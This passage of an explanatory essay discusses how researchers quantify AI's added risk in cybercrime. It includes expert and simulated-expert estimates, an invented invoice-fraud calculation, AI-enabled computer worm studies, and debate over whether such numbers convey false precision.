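| Harm per success | AI could find more damaging data to threaten victims with | Ransoms depend on company policy and what the victim can afford |

The New York University ransomware prototype would help little in estimating this risk, because it mainly provides evidence about the steps after the break-in. Some experts expected AI to add little damage at those steps, because gangs have spent about ten years refining ransomware by trial and error.

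Experts may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a survey about harmful AI persuasion in which people who gave low estimates tended to focus on the barriers to an attack, while those who gave high estimates seemed to assume that the attacker had overcome them. Researchers could reduce the confusion by asking separately how likely an attacker is to get past the barriers and how much harm would follow.

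Because the process takes experts weeks or months, the SaferAI researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security experts to make the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. The finding from the risk models that no single factor dominates uplift is therefore based mostly on estimates from simulated experts, who agreed least with the human experts on three of the four factors.

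Prototypes, controlled trials and incident reports could also feed into these risk models. Murray and colleagues relied on benchmarks instead because they take few resources to repeat on every new AI model, while a prototype's result applies to one model and soon goes out of date.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. It uses the formula:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

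Suppose 100 gangs trick companies into paying false invoices. Without AI, each gang targets 500 companies a year and succeeds with 2% of them, or ten. Each success costs the victim $50,000, so the expected harm is $50 million a year.

Researchers then build a prototype whose messages fool twice as many companies. If nothing else limits the gangs, the harm doubles to $100 million. But a gang needs a bank account to receive each payment. Suppose banks close every account after one fraud, and each gang can get only 11 accounts a year. The gang now fools 20 companies instead of 10 but can collect from only 11, so the harm rises by 10%.

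In another version, accounts are plentiful and the gangs' main limit is labour. AI's messages are only half as convincing as a person's, but they take so little work that each gang can try 5,000 companies. Each gang now succeeds 50 times a year instead of 10, so the total harm is five times the baseline.

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
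|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 500 | 2% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| AI fools twice as many companies, accounts are scarce | 100 | 500 | 2.2% | $50,000 | $55 million |
| AI fools twice as many companies, accounts are plentiful | 100 | 500 | 4% | $50,000 | $100 million |
| AI is half as convincing but allows ten times the attempts, accounts are plentiful | 100 | 5,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $250 million |

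The harm due to AI is each row's harm minus the first row's, similar to the formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). It is $5 million in the second row and $200 million in the last. A test of persuasiveness alone would rank these two cases in the wrong order, because the AI in the last row is worse than a human at fooling people. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about automated hacking, which can be profitable despite a low success rate if attempts are cheap.

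The example also shows how multiplication can hide a bottleneck. If an analyst doubles the chance of success at one step, the formula doubles the total harm, however difficult the other steps are. The shortage of accounts limits the number of successes, but the analyst can include that limit only if they know about it. If accounts were scarce in the last row too, the harm would be $55 million instead of $250 million.

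The factors can also affect each other. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that a very profitable attack would attract many more attempts, while heavy losses would make defenders improve their security. If the higher profits in the last row drew in another 100 gangs, the harm would double again to $500 million. If banks then blocked half of the payments, it would fall back to $250 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet link the number of attackers to their chance of success. The commenter suggested asking experts directly about total damage. This lets the experts consider such reactions, but makes it harder to see why they disagree.

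### Computer worms: a model and a prototype

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses both approaches. A worm is malware that spreads by itself between computers. Halstead and Righetti examine worms that destroy or lock data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms used powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked no more than two months earlier. Halstead and Righetti infer that developing such exploits is the main bottleneck, because attackers released two major worms soon after getting them for free.

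They asked security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that anyone could download an AI without safeguards, and that it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. A model based on attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage gave an increase in expected losses of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk rose about three to five times.

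The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about some of its causes, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Their agreement is only moderately reassuring, because errors about the causes can cancel out and all the respondents had read a draft of the same report.

Respondents were much less successful at predicting when AI would reach this level. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but after Claude Mythos appeared in 2026, Halstead and Righetti considered both dates conservative. The damage estimate is still usable because it depends on what AI can do rather than when it becomes able to do it.

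Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) describes a University of Toronto prototype worm that exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week without human help. The worm looked for different flaws as it spread instead of relying on a single powerful exploit. If this works on real, defended networks, attackers may be able to avoid the central bottleneck in Halstead and Righetti's model. Risk modellers therefore have a reason to add this path to their calculations, although the prototype can't show how much damage such a worm would do.

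Such surprises are one reason why methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries don't transfer easily to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

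### Do the numbers convey false precision?

A common objection is that these estimates look more exact than the evidence allows. That is fair, because multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. Suppose each of the four numbers in the invented example could be up to three times too high or too low. If all four errors went the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the comparable range would still be about nine times too high to nine times too low. The $50 million baseline could then be anywhere from about $6 million to $450 million.

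Even the baseline for real cybercrime is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compared 27 estimates to produce a better one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and Halstead and Righetti describe their own as order-of-magnitude guides.

Defenders of quantitative estimates reply that vague words don't remove the uncertainty. Two experts may both call a risk "significant" when one expects losses to rise by 20% and the other expects them to rise tenfold. Stating their estimates as numbers exposes that disagreement, and breaking the estimates into factors shows where it comes from. Events can also prove a number wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts ten times the damage and losses hardly change, its makers should review it.

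The reply is convincing about locating disagreements, but less so about testing predictions. A tenfold rise in ransomware losses would be hard to miss, but changes in defences, policing and reporting could easily hide a 50% rise. In biology, even a large error might go unnoticed for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected a substantial increase if AI passed certain tests. But if the risk tripled from 0.5% to 1.5% a year, the chance of going ten years without such an epidemic would fall only from 95% to 86%.

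A rough estimate can still support a decision if every value in its range leads to the same choice. In the last row of the invented example, AI adds $200 million of harm a year. If that figure could be up to nine times too high or too low, the true value lies between about $22 million and $1.8 billion. A safeguard that prevents half of the added harm for $5 million a year is worth its cost anywhere in that range. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, it is worth its cost in only part of the range, so the decision requires better evidence about the gangs.
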